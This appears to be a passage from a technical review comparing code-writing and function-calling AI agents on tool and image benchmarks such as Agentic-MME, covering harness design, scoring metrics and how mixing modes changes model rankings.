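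The 70 tasks use GeoJSON, a text format for map data, and range from drawing a buffer zone around a shape to choosing a site by several criteria. One copy of the model plans the steps and another carries them out. In function mode, the second copy calls one of 40 ready-made functions at each step. In code mode, it writes free-form code with libraries such as GeoPandas.

| Tasks | Solved in function mode | Solved in code mode |
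|---|---|---|
| Basic (40) | 37 | 39 |
| Intermediate (20) | 17 | 20 |
| Advanced (10) | 6 | 9 |
| All (70) | 60 | 68 |

The gap is wider on the harder tasks, but three advanced tasks are weak evidence of a trend. Luo and colleagues also tested seven combinations of planning and executing models, and code did better in all of them. Its lead ranged from one task with GLM-4 to 12 with GPT-4o-mini.

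This result is only partly due to code as a notation. The code agent also had the repair loop and could write any operation the libraries support, while the function agent had to find a suitable function in a fixed list. In one advanced task, a map of population density by county, the function agent added an empty column for the density and then called the wrong function to fill it. The code agent looked at the data first, found the fields for area and population, and did the division itself. Part of its success there came from a better plan, which the function agent could in principle have made too.

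### What happens when the functions return real values

The chain test partly compares Python's arithmetic with the model's own, because Patel and colleagues' stubs return only the arguments they receive. In one entry, the task is to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then the perimeter of a square whose side is that circumference. In code mode, the script calls the first function, discards the result, computes 2 × π × 7 = 43.98 itself and passes this to the second function. In function mode, the first call doesn't return the circumference either, so the model has to work out 43.98 without an interpreter.

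On chains, code mode matches or beats function mode for seven of the 14 models and trails for the other seven. Code leads by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls, but only ten entries have 13 or more. Patel and colleagues attribute the lead to the extra turn that function mode needs for each link, but arithmetic errors that accumulate along the chain could explain it just as well. Neither mode has to read an unknown value from one result and use it in the next call, as a real chain would require.

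Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested agents on functions that do return data. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Rai built a simulated company with 42 tools for things like billing, chat, logs and inventory, and checked whether the agent left the company's records in the right state. Three open models attempted 119 tasks. Function mode put every tool's schema in the prompt. In code mode, the agent searched for tools, received Python stubs and could run up to three scripts.

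Rai also used two versions of the stubs. One gave only a function's return type, a dictionary or a list, while the other included a handwritten hint that described the result and named its fields.

| Model, tasks solved (%) | Function mode | Code, no hints | Code with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 97.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6 | 66.4 | 89.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 16.0 | 55.5 |

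For Gemma and Nemotron, which mode does better depends on the hints. Without them, the model has to guess the field names, and even three tries at a script often weren't enough. Qwen hardly needed the hints. It is level with Gemma in function mode but leads by 31 points in code mode without hints. A tester who used stubs without them would therefore see a large difference in ability that doesn't appear with function calls.

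The tasks come from 21 templates, so the 119 results are not fully independent. The effect of the hints on Gemma and Nemotron still holds when Rai accounts for this. With hints, code's lead over function mode is clear for Qwen and Nemotron, but the 2.5-point lead for Gemma could be due to chance. Rai wrote the hints and tuned them on practice tasks, so automatically generated descriptions might help less.

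Rai's two modes also differed in the search step. To remove this difference, Rai had a small separate model choose a short list of tools for each task and gave both modes the same kind of list. Code still did better for all three models: 98.3% against 82.4% for Qwen, 93.3% against 86.6% for Gemma, and 67.2% against 56.3% for Nemotron. In this test, a code agent that got stuck could fall back on function calls, and Nemotron did so in 13% of its runs. On Rai's combined measure of success, tokens and time, only Qwen's advantage held under the stricter statistics.

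Training also affects how well a model writes code that calls shared functions. In *HyperTool*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3 models a tool that accepts a block of code, which can call all the other tools. Average accuracy on the MCP-Universe benchmark rose from 9.9% to 33.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 15.7% to 35.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model. But Du and colleagues had also trained both models on successful examples in the new format. Without that training, the same models reached 20.9% and 25.5% with CodeAct. Code actions alone can therefore produce roughly half of the improvement, and the rest may be due as much to practice on similar tasks as to the interface.

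### Agents that could run code all along

The modes differ much less when every version of the agent can already run programs. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested two coding agents with three sets of tools. The first was the agent's normal set, which included a shell and structured functions for reading and editing files. The second removed the editing functions. The third had only `execute_code`, which runs Python and shell commands and keeps variables between calls.

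Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex used GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 real software issues three times with every tool set. The table compares `execute_code` alone with the cheaper of the other two sets.

| Tasks and agent | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computation, Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% (not significant) |
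| Software issues, Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Software issues, Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate is significant. This fits Liu and Han's results, since an agent that loses a function for editing files can still edit them with a script. The result is weak evidence about agents that have only a fixed list of business functions and no way to compute.

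The costs depend on the agent. Claude Code has a compact function for replacing text in a file, and without it Sonnet had to write a small program for each edit. Sonnet's output on the software issues grew by 40%, and the increase was larger where the edits were longer. Codex saved money because one script could replace several shell commands, and because GPT-5.5 wrote scripts that printed only the part of a file it needed. Codex has no setting to turn off its editing tool, so the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. According to the logs, the agent used the tool in very few runs.

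Xu and colleagues similarly found in their repository tests that the effect of the interface depended on a model's habits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 often join several shell commands into one line, and they used more steps and tokens when given small structured functions. Qwen3Coder-30B tends to issue commands one at a time, and it became more efficient with the same functions.

### Which tasks favour which mode

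Code most clearly helps when a request needs many calls that don't depend on judgement, though function mode often handles many such calls well too. In Patel and colleagues' test with 7 to 48 independent calls, ten of the 14 models were perfect in both modes. GPT-5 was the main exception, with 71.9% in function mode and 96.9% in code. Claude Sonnet 5 made every call in function mode up to 70, began to leave some out at 72 and failed every entry at 100, while its scripts still made all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol had no such limit. Code was cheaper only above about 26 calls, because its instructions add a fixed amount to the prompt.

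A long list of tools also favours code, though perhaps for a different reason. In Patel and colleagues' data, going from a handful of schemas to 128 lowered the average function-mode score by only 2.3 points. The code-mode score rose by 5.5 points, almost entirely because of the three models with newline trouble, but at 78.1% it was still below function mode's 81.3%. Rai tested longer lists on ten tasks, with Qwen as the agent. At 200 tools, function mode used 148,000 tokens per task and code mode used 7,800. At 2,000 tools, the schemas no longer fitted into the context window and function mode solved none of the tasks, while code mode solved nine. But only the code agent could search for tools. A search tool like the one in Ma and colleagues' function mode might have prevented the function agent's failure.

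Function calls do better when the agent has to read each result before deciding what to do next. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes on 34 tasks with real MCP servers. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of which had the newline problem on BFCL. In this test the agent could rewrite a failed program, and language-model judges rated the quality of the results as mostly similar in the two modes. Code took less time and far fewer turns.

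The exceptions depend on how the tasks are structured. Code suited unit conversion, scientific computing and requests that branch into many independent lookups. Function mode sometimes did better on Wikipedia and Reddit tasks, where the agent has to judge what is relevant and refine a summary as it reads. Code also did worse on some of the tasks that involved three servers. The agent had to write the whole plan in advance, and when it left out a condition, the program kept running. A function-mode agent could notice the problem in the next result and change course. Only four tasks involved three servers, so these results are weak evidence of how often code fails this way.

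For recent models, the choice of mode matters little on tasks that need one call or a few simple ones. On BFCL's basic single-call entries, the 14 models averaged 86.1% in function mode and 89.5% in code. The remaining difference depends mostly on whether the model writes the format reliably.

Many real tasks contain both kinds of work, and agents that have both modes available use code heavily. In some runs of *E-Bench* (2026), a set of 323 multi-step tasks based on real products, models could use a code tool alongside the ordinary functions. Claude Opus 4.8 used code every time on 99% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on all of them. Across models, the tasks on which an agent always chose code were those that otherwise took the most function calls. On these tasks, the code tool sharply reduced the number of calls and often raised the score. Using code this heavily may not always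 be wise. Du and colleagues give much the same advice as OpenAI's guide, and add that a script should return any result that might reveal an unfamiliar data format.

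## How does a harness make code and function calls comparable on image tasks?

When an agent adds up invoices, a script and a series of function calls both produce a number, so a scorer can compare the numbers. On a photograph, much of the agent's work produces more pictures. For example, the agent might crop a shop sign out of a street scene and read the name from the enlarged crop. To check whether it really found the sign, a scorer needs a record of which pictures the agent made and how. The list of calls contains most of this information in function mode, but in free-form code the scorer has to extract it from programs that every model writes differently.

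A crop alone can take several forms. If the sign lies between pixel columns 488 and 976 and between rows 699 and 1048, any of these Python expressions cuts it out:

```python
img.crop((488, 699, 976, 1048))
arr[699:1048, 488:976]
cv2.getRectSubPix(arr, (488, 349), (731.5, 873))
```

The first program uses Pillow, the image library imported as PIL, and lists the left, top, right and bottom edges. The second slices a NumPy array, with rows before columns. The third uses OpenCV and gives the crop's size and centre. Only the first contains the word "crop", so a scorer that searched programs for that word would miss the other two.

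Differences in how models output images cause similar trouble. One model may save its crop as `sign.png` and another as `zoomed_1.jpg`, while a third only tries to display it in a window that the sandbox doesn't have. Models may also try to use particular folders because they learned to use tools in a sandbox that had them. According to Wei and colleagues, smaller models often stick to what they learned even when the prompt tells them otherwise. If the harness looks only in its own output folder, it will miss a good crop saved elsewhere.

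Function calls avoid most of these problems but have their own conventions, such as how images are numbered. The original picture is always `img_1` in *AdaReasoner* (2026), a system in which models combine image tools, but it is image 0 in Agentic-MME. A model that follows AdaReasoner's numbering in Agentic-MME might select image 1 and get an edited picture instead of the original, or an error if it hasn't edited anything yet.

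### The Agentic-MME benchmark

Wei and colleagues released Agentic-MME in April 2026 with a harness that supports both code and function calls. The benchmark has 418 tasks in six domains. Each task asks a question about one or more images, and the answer depends on a detail that is hard to see. The detail may be tiny, dark, tilted or mirrored, and 43% of the annotated details cover less than a tenth of the image.

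To make sure editing the image would matter, annotators asked a strong model, such as Gemini 3 Pro, to describe the raw image. They looked for details that the model missed or made up, edited the image until the model could read them, and wrote a question about them. They also recorded reference solutions with over 2,000 checkpoints in total. A checkpoint is an intermediate step that a scorer looks for in the trace.

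| Level | Share of tasks | Tool calls in the human solution | Checkpoints per task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 1.21 | 2.89 | Crop a blackboard and read its first line |
| 2 | 32.1% | 2.42 | 4.64 | Count clipboards, lights and radiator panels in three crops, then combine the counts |
| 3 | 19.4% | 4.07 | 6.67 | Identify a firm from a blurry sign, look up its history and combine it with another detail |

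One Level 3 photograph shows a petrol station with a "For Sale" sign in the background. The question asks for the difference between the price of regular petrol on the station's board and the average US price in the year when the estate agency on the sign was founded. The human solver crops the sign, reads "Aronov" and confirms the name with a reverse image search. One web search shows that the firm was founded in 1952, and another shows that petrol cost an average of $0.27 that year. A second crop shows a price of $2.89 on the board, so the answer is 2.62. The task requires both image editing and search, because the agent has to read the sign before it can look up the firm.

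In function mode, the agent has 13 image functions. Four change the geometry (`crop`, `rotate`, `flip` and `resize`), five change colour or contrast (`grayscale`, `autocontrast`, `invert`, `equalize` and `threshold`), and the other four are `blur`, `sharpen`, `denoise` and `edge_detect`. The prompt also describes a fourteenth, `enhance`, which is missing from the published schemas. In code mode, the agent can use Pillow, OpenCV, NumPy, Matplotlib and SciPy.

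Both modes also share four web functions for text search, reverse image search, reading a page and downloading an image. The released version disables the download function.

The harness allows the two modes to have different image operations. In one Level 3 task, the human solution estimates the number of tiles on a wall by measuring how often the grout lines repeat across the whole picture. A script can make that measurement in one run. In function-calling mode, the closest function is `edge_detect`, which returns a picture of the edges and leaves the counting to the model.

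### What the harness standardises

The harness numbers every picture in order, starting with the original input as image 0. In function mode, every image call has to include an `image_index`, so the log shows which picture the agent edited. For example, if an agent crops the original to make image 1 and then rotates a picture, the index shows whether it rotated the crop or the original.

The numbers also determine the file names. Image 1 is `transformed_image_1.png`, image 2 is `transformed_image_2.png`, and so on. In code mode, the prompt includes an instruction to save results under these names. The search functions use the same names, so an agent that has cropped a logo with a script can pass `transformed_image_1.png` to the reverse image search.

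The harness passes file locations to scripts through two environment variables, which are named values a program can read when it runs. `ORIGINAL_IMAGE_PATH` gives the location of the input picture, and `PROCESSED_IMAGE_SAVE_PATH` gives the folder for results. The same script therefore works on any computer that runs the harness.

When a model doesn't follow the instructions about where to save files, the harness redirects its save paths. If a script tries to save a crop to a folder path the model learned in training, the sandbox can change the destination before writing the file. This prevents a correct crop from being lost because it was saved to the wrong folder. It also removes a small part of the test, since the agent can get credit for its image work without following the folder instructions.

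After a script finishes, the harness automatically sends the model all new pictures with their numbers, along with any printed output and error messages. In function mode, the agent also sees the new picture after each operation. Without this step, a code agent would have to find a way to open its own crop, which might take another turn. The two modes still differ because a script can produce several pictures before the model sees any of them, while a single image call usually produces one.

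The agent may not take an action and give its final answer in the same turn. A model that writes a crop script and an answer together has answered without looking at the crop. If the answer is right, the trace would make it look as if the crop had helped. Wei and colleagues describe this as a rule for both modes, though it appears explicitly only in the code-mode prompt.

The harness logs search queries and their results, and can save them for each task. With replay turned on, it reuses the saved results instead of contacting the web, so changes in the search engine's ranking or in the pages don't affect a repeated search. Replay helps less when two agents phrase their searches differently, since a new query may have no saved result.

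Wei and colleagues also adjusted the environment for individual models, whose usual sandboxes differ in libraries, file handling and output formats. People then checked and corrected how the harness ran the programs and how it identified the resulting pictures. These corrections probably removed failures that had little to do with ability. However, the paper doesn't list which model received which adjustment, so another team couldn't repeat the process from the description alone.

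### One crop in both modes

Suppose the shop sign is in a picture 1,952 pixels wide and 1,747 pixels high, the average size in Agentic-MME. In function mode, the agent gives the corners of the crop on a scale from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the picture:

```json
{
  "name": "crop",
  "arguments": {
    "image_index": 0,
    "bbox_2d": [250, 400, 500, 600],
    "label": "shop sign"
  }
}
```

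The four numbers are the positions of the left, top, right and bottom edges. The function converts each to pixels by dividing it by 1,000 and multiplying by the picture's width or height.

| Edge | Function mode | Calculation | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 250 | 0.250 × 1,952 | 488 |
| Top | 400 | 0.400 × 1,747 = 698.8 | 699 |
| Right | 500 | 0.500 × 1,952 | 976 |
| Bottom | 600 | 0.600 × 1,747 = 1,048.2 | 1,048 |

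In code mode, the agent has to supply the pixel values itself:

```python
import os
from PIL import Image

img = Image.open(os.environ["ORIGINAL_IMAGE_PATH"])
sign = img.crop((488, 699, 976, 1048))
sign.save(os.path.join(
    os.environ["PROCESSED_IMAGE_SAVE_PATH"],
    "transformed_image_1.png",
))
```

Both versions produce a picture of 488 by 349 pixels, which the harness stores as `transformed_image_1.png` and shows to the model as image 1. A simplified log entry that fits Wei and colleagues' description would then be the same for both:

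```json
{
  "operation": "crop",
  "source_image": 0,
  "new_image": 1,
  "file": "transformed_image_1.png"
}
```

I leave the edges out of this entry because a function call always includes them, but a script may calculate them while it runs.

The need for pixel values gives the code agent an extra way to go wrong. Some services shrink large pictures before the model sees them. If the model sees the street scene at half its size, the sign appears to lie between columns 244 and 488. A script that uses those numbers on the full-size file cuts out a different part of the street. The agent can avoid this by reading the size from the file and working with fractions:

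```python
w, h = img.size
sign = img.crop((
    round(0.25 * w), round(0.40 * h),
    round(0.50 * w), round(0.60 * h),
))
```

The crop function does this automatically. An agent that omits this step will get the wrong crop even if it located the sign correctly.

Enlarging the crop also takes different steps. With the function, setting the optional `zoom_scale` argument to 2 doubles the crop's width and height in the same call. The code agent has to add a line such as `sign = sign.resize((976, 698))`. A person would call both zooming in on the sign, but a scorer that processes the program would record a crop followed by a resize.

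### How a syntax tree turns code into operations

A harness can read the name of an operation directly from a function call. For code, Wei and colleagues use a syntax tree (AST), which is a program parsed into its grammatical parts. Python's standard library can build one from the text of a script. Simplified, the trees for two of the crops above look like this:

```text
img.crop((488, 699, 976, 1048))
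  method call: crop
    object: img
    arguments: 488, 699, 976, 1048

arr[699:1048, 488:976]
  selection from: arr
    rows: 699 to 1048
    columns: 488 to 976
```

The tree drops spacing and comments, so scripts that differ only in layout produce the same structure. A tracer, the part of the harness that looks for operations in the tree, can then translate different patterns into one shared name. Wei and colleagues describe their tracer only in outline and don't list its patterns in the paper, but a tracer for Agentic-MME would need rules along these lines:

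| Code the model might write | Shared name |
|---|---|
| `img.crop(box)` or `arr[y1:y2, x1:x2]` | `crop` |
| `img.rotate(90)` or `np.rot90(arr)` | `rotate` |
| `ImageOps.mirror(img)` or `arr[:, ::-1]` | `flip` |
| `img.convert("L")` or `cv2.cvtColor(arr, cv2.COLOR_BGR2GRAY)` | `grayscale` |

Some of the rules need more than a list of names. The NumPy crop and the NumPy flip both select part of an array, so the tracer has to check the numbers inside the brackets to tell them apart. It also has to confirm that `arr` holds a picture, because programs select rows and columns from tables too. It can do this by following the variable back to the line that created it, such as `arr = cv2.imread(path)`.

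Annotators recorded the tool or Python operation that each step required. The scorer compares these with the operations the tracer detected, or with the calls themselves in function mode. If the tracer missed an unusual way of cropping, a code agent's process score would be lower, but the agent would still get full credit for a correct answer.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of tasks for which the agent gives the right final answer. The harness puts the answer into a standard form and compares it with the answer key, allowing for small variations. This doesn't require a language model as judge, because the annotators wrote questions with short answers and specified the format. The harness scores both modes the same way.

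The other scores depend on the trace. S is the fraction of search checkpoints that the agent passes. For each one, a language model, normally GPT-4o-mini, receives the agent's queries, a summary of the results and a description of what the agent should have found. The judge accepts any reasonable query, but the agent passes only if the results contain the expected information. (The paper's appendix also puts the choice of image operation under S. The main text puts it under V, and I follow that definition here.)

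V measures the image work and has two parts. V_tool is the fraction of visual steps at which the agent attempted the required kind of operation. V_true is the fraction for which it produced an image that shows the evidence. An agent that crops the sky instead of the sign can get credit under V_tool but not V_true.

To check V_true, the harness gives each picture to a judge model with a specific question, such as "What is the road name shown in this crop?", and compares the reply with the expected answer. The agent passes the checkpoint if any one picture passes. Wei and colleagues chose this rule because the harness adds every picture to the agent's context, so the agent has seen the evidence if any picture contains it. The rule also lets an agent improve its chance of passing by saving many crops.

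Overthink measures how many more calls the agent made than the human solution:

```text
Overthink = max(0, agent calls − human calls) / (human calls + 1)
```

A call here is a function call or an executed block of code that produces something new for the agent to look at. An agent that uses fewer calls than the human gets an Overthink of 0. Three extra calls give an Overthink of 1.5 if the human needed one call and 0.6 if the human needed four.

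The human solution to the petrol station task takes five calls. Suppose an agent crops the sign correctly and finds all the information it needs online, but then crops the price board three times without including the regular price, and finally guesses. If each search and each crop in the human solution has one checkpoint, the agent scores as follows.

| Score | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | The guess is wrong |
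| S | 3/3 | All three searches returned the expected information |
| V_tool | 2/2 | The agent tried to crop both the sign and the board |
| V_true | 1/2 | Only the crop of the sign shows the evidence |
| Overthink | (7 − 5) / (5 + 1) ≈ 0.33 | The agent made seven calls |

The scores show that the failure occurred in the last crop, which accuracy alone would not show. But Overthink would be lower if the agent used code. A single script could save all three crops of the price board and count as one call, which would reduce the total to five calls and Overthink to 0.

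Wei and colleagues tested how much the process scores depend on the judge by having three models and human experts score Gemini 3 Pro's function-mode results. S ranged from 28.4% to 29.6% and V from 63.3% to 65.6%, with the human scores inside both ranges. This is good evidence that the choice of judge matters little for those traces. The test didn't include code-mode traces, so we can't tell from it whether the tracer and the file handling work equally well.

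### How other image benchmarks provide tools

Few of the other benchmarks score both code and function calls from one log. *VTC-Bench* (2026) offers over 30 ready-made functions based on OpenCV, including some that Agentic-MME lacks, such as a Fourier transform and a search for a matching image region. In AgentVista (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026), agents process images with code and also have tools for web search, image search and page navigation.

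VisualToolBench gives every model the same set of tools. *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 1,204 tasks, about half of them conversations with several user messages. According to its leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, the main image tool is `python_image_processing`, which lets a model edit pictures repeatedly and look at the results. The other five tools include a general Python interpreter, web search and a calculator. Each agent can make up to 20 calls per task, while human solutions typically need fewer than five.

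When Scale Labs took the tools away, GPT-5's performance fell by 11% to 14%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 2.7%. Because the test used only one interface, we can't tell whether Gemini was worse at working with images or whether this interface suited it poorly. Also unlike Agentic-MME, which has checkpoints for each intermediate picture, this test uses a language model to score the quality of the response against written criteria.

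*TIR-Bench* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) lets each system keep its own tools. It has 1,215 questions in 13 categories, such as solving mazes, reading instruments and finding small differences between pictures. o3 used OpenAI's own code interpreter, while GPT-4.1 could write code through a separate harness called PyVision. The benchmark scores only the final answers.

Code raised o3's score from 26.9% to 46.0% and GPT-4.1's from 18.8% to 31.8%. The larger gain for o3 could come from the model or from its interpreter. But on questions about how much of a picture an object covers, o3's score fell slightly, from 34.2% to 31.7%. Li and colleagues say these questions call for a separate model that outlines objects, which o3 couldn't use from its interpreter.

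Li and colleagues compared the two modes directly on one small task, finding the angle that would turn a picture upright. In function mode, the model only had to pass an angle to a ready-made `rotate` function. In code mode, it had to write the rotation code itself. They tried three prompts: the question alone, a version that suggested using the tool, and a version that told the model to test the angles in the answer options. The table shows the average number of calls per question for the first and last prompts.

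| Model | Function, question only | Function, told to test angles | Code, question only | Code, told to test angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 4.29 | 2.15 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 4.68 | 1.32 | 3.95 |
| o4-mini | 0.07 | 2.87 | 3.43 | 2.68 |
| o3 | 0.33 | 3.59 | 6.05 | 5.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 1.09 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

When the prompt contained only the question, the OpenAI models almost never called the function but often wrote code. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reverse. When the prompt told GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to test the angles, they used the function slightly more than code. Evidently they could already use the function, so their never calling it under the first prompt doesn't measure ability. Most models were also more accurate with the more explicit prompt.

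Normalising files and operations therefore isn't enough if the prompts encourage tool use more strongly in one mode than in the other. The wording can also affect comparisons between models. Li and colleagues conclude that newer models such as o3 make many more calls than older ones such as GPT-4o. That is true for code under every prompt, but GPT-4o made more calls than o3 when the prompt told the models to test the angles with the function.

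## What happened when the same models took the same image tasks in both modes?

Wei and colleagues ran 11 models on Agentic-MME, once in code mode and once in function mode. Every model answered more questions correctly with function calls. The gap averaged 4.3 points and ranged from 0.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B to 9.0 for Kimi K2.5.

| Model, accuracy (%) | Code | Function | Difference | Code, Level 3 | Function, Level 3 |
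|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.5 | 56.3 | +6.8 | 23.0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.7 | 52.2 | +4.5 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 44.5 | 47.1 | +2.6 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.0 | 44.0 | +9.0 | 8.8 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.5 | 37.7 | +4.2 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.2 | 35.0 | +3.8 | 13.5 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.5 | 34.9 | +6.4 | 2.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 27.4 | 29.9 | +2.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
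| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.3 | 26.6 | +0.3 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | +2.7 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Thyme | 18.0 | 23.0 | +5.0 | 6.2 | 2.5 |

There were 418 tasks, so a gap of 0.3 points is about one task and a gap of 9.0 points is about 38. Wei and colleagues published only one score per model in each mode, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why function mode scored higher for all 11 models, even though the models shared the same tasks.

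The gap between the two modes is small compared with the benefit of having tools at all. Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.2% without tools. Code added 19.3 points and function calls added 26.1. Both scores with tools are far below the 93.8% that people achieved.

DeepEyesV2 and Thyme did better with function calls, which is surprising because their developers built both models around code. However, Agentic-MME's sandbox may differ from the ones they trained in.

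On Level 3, the hardest tasks, three small open models (Qwen3-VL-8B, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme) scored higher in code mode than in function mode. Level 3 has only 81 tasks, so each lead is three to five tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B scored the same in both modes. For the six highest-scoring models, function mode's average lead was largest on Level 3, at 7.0 points, compared with 4.6 on Level 1 and 3.9 on Level 2.

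That growth is some evidence against the idea that code's flexibility helps on hard tasks. Level 3 includes problems such as the tile count, which is easier to do with a script than with the image functions. Either such problems are rare or the stronger models gained little from that flexibility.

### What the gap does to rankings

The 11 models rank in the same order in both modes. By the same decomposition used earlier, the model accounts for about 95% of the variance in the 22 overall scores, the mode for 4%, and their interaction and run noise together for 1%. The model's share is so large partly because the models vary widely in ability, from Thyme to Gemini 3 Pro.

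The order is less stable when a leaderboard mixes the modes. Suppose it lists Gemini 3 Pro's code score, 49.5%, next to Gemini 3 Flash's function score, 52.2%. Flash now appears to be the better model, although Pro beats it in both modes. The 11 models form 55 pairs. If the better model in each pair uses code and the other uses functions, seven pairs change order:

| Better model, code score (%) | Other model, function score (%) |
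|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, 49.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.5, 35.0 | GPT-5-mini, 37.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, 33.5 | GPT-5.2, 35.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, 33.5 | Qwen3-VL-235B, 34.9 |
| GPT-5.2, 31.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B, 34.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, 28.5 | Qwen3-VL-32B, 29.9 |
| DeepEyesV2, 22.5 | Thyme, 23.0 |

Kimi K2.5 in code mode also ties with GPT-5.2 in function mode at 35.0%. Only seven of the 55 pairs change order, but most of the pairs are far apart. Six of the ten pairs that are adjacent in the ranking change order.

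Mixing the modes the other way exaggerates differences between models. Kimi K2.5 leads GPT-5-mini by 1.5 points when both write code and by 6.3 when both call functions. Comparing Kimi's function-calling score with GPT-5-mini's code score would put Kimi ahead by 10.5 points.

Despite the shared order, the models' rankings within each level differ between code mode and function mode. One pair of models changes order on Level 1, five pairs on Level 2 and 11 on Level 3. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B is fifth on Level 3 with code and tenth with functions, while Qwen3-VL-235B rises from last to seventh. Some of this is surely noise, since the harder levels have fewer tasks and many of the Level 3 scores are close together.

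### Image scores change far more than accuracy

The process score for image work, V, changes by an average of 18 points between modes. The process score for search, S, never changes by more than 2.9 points, which makes sense because agents search by function call in both modes.

| Model | V, code (%) | V, function (%) | Calls per task, code | Calls per task, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.8 | 64.1 | 9.28 | 4.66 |
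| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 59.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 45.0 | 58.8 | 7.72 | 5.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.8 | 47.3 | 9.43 | 4.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.1 | 53.1 | 12.13 | 7.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.4 | 58.1 | 5.50 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 17.3 | 35.7 | 8.66 | 3.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.5 | 12.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2 | 12.3 | – | – |
| DeepEyesV2 | 12.9 | 26.5 | 1.98 | 1.95 |
| Thyme | 36.9 | 25.1 | – | – |

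(Wei and colleagues published call counts for only seven of the models.)

GPT-5.2 changed the most, from 10.4% with code to 58.1% with functions. Wei and colleagues report that it seldom wrote image-processing code. Its V_tool score, which counts attempts at the required operation, was at most 7.6% on any level in code mode and over 70% on every level in function mode. Its accuracy differed by only 3.8 points between the two modes.

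A separate test with Gemini 3 Flash helps explain why accuracy changed so little. Flash answered 39.8% of the questions correctly with no tools, 46.7% with only search, and 52.2% with search and image functions. When it also received the annotators' processed images, such as correct crops, it reached 58.4%, about 12 points higher than with search alone. If GPT-5.2 is similar, even a very large change in V should move its accuracy by only a few points. In code mode, GPT-5.2 probably worked much like an agent that could search but not edit images.

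V_tool also seems to understate how much image work GPT-5.2 did with code. On Level 1, its V_true, which requires a picture that shows the evidence, was 21.1% in code mode, nearly three times its V_tool of 7.6%. Because the released harness disables image downloads, its new pictures must have come from code. GPT-5.2 therefore either used operations that the annotators hadn't listed or wrote operations that the tracer didn't recognise. With functions, its Level 1 V_true was 39.1%, about twice as high as with code, whereas its V_tool was ten times as high.

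Kimi K2.5 shows the same pattern. Its V_tool on Level 1 was 21.7% with code and 60.9% with functions, but its V_true scores were much closer, at 27.3% and 34.5%. A few Qwen models also score higher on V_true than on V_tool in function mode, where the scorer reads the operations directly from the calls. An unlisted operation can therefore reveal the evidence, so the tracer may not be the cause of the gap in code mode. But V_true is less than twice V_tool in those Qwen cases, while in code mode it is up to 2.8 times V_tool for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 times for Kimi.

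V, however, was higher with code for GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-VL-32B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Thyme. On Level 1, Qwen3-VL-32B attempted the required operation (V_tool) at 66.4% of the visual steps with code and 17.1% with functions, but it obtained the evidence (V_true) at only 9.7% with code and 9.4% with functions. The extra attempts mostly produced useless images, and its accuracy on that level was 4.1 points lower with code. Thyme's Level 1 results were similar, with V_tool at 63.3% with code and 23.8% with functions, and V_true at 13.0% and 13.7%.

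The difference between modes is more consistent for V_true than for V. Across the 11 models and three levels, V_true is higher with function calls than with code in 30 of 33 comparisons. Agents thus obtained usable images more often with function calls, even where they made fewer attempts.

But a model can produce a usable picture and still answer incorrectly. Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest V_true of any model on Level 3, 48.4% in function mode, but answered only 10.1% of those questions correctly. It passed 8.1% of the search checkpoints on that level, so it often had the right crop but not the fact it needed from the web. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) offers a more direct way to study this, with two of its five test settings isolating whether an agent's behaviour depends more on the tool request it wrote or on the result that came back.

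### Why code took more calls

All seven models with published counts made more calls in code mode than in function-calling mode. The difference was negligible for DeepEyesV2, but the other six made 1.5 to 2.6 times as many calls. On tasks with text functions, code often reduced the number of calls because one script could replace a long series of them.

Image tasks offer fewer chances to save calls this way, because an agent usually has to look at a crop before deciding whether to enlarge it, move it or search for what it shows. A script can still combine operations such as cropping and sharpening when the agent doesn't need to see the image between them. Such a script counts as one call, so the call counts, if anything, understate how much more image work the agents attempted with code.

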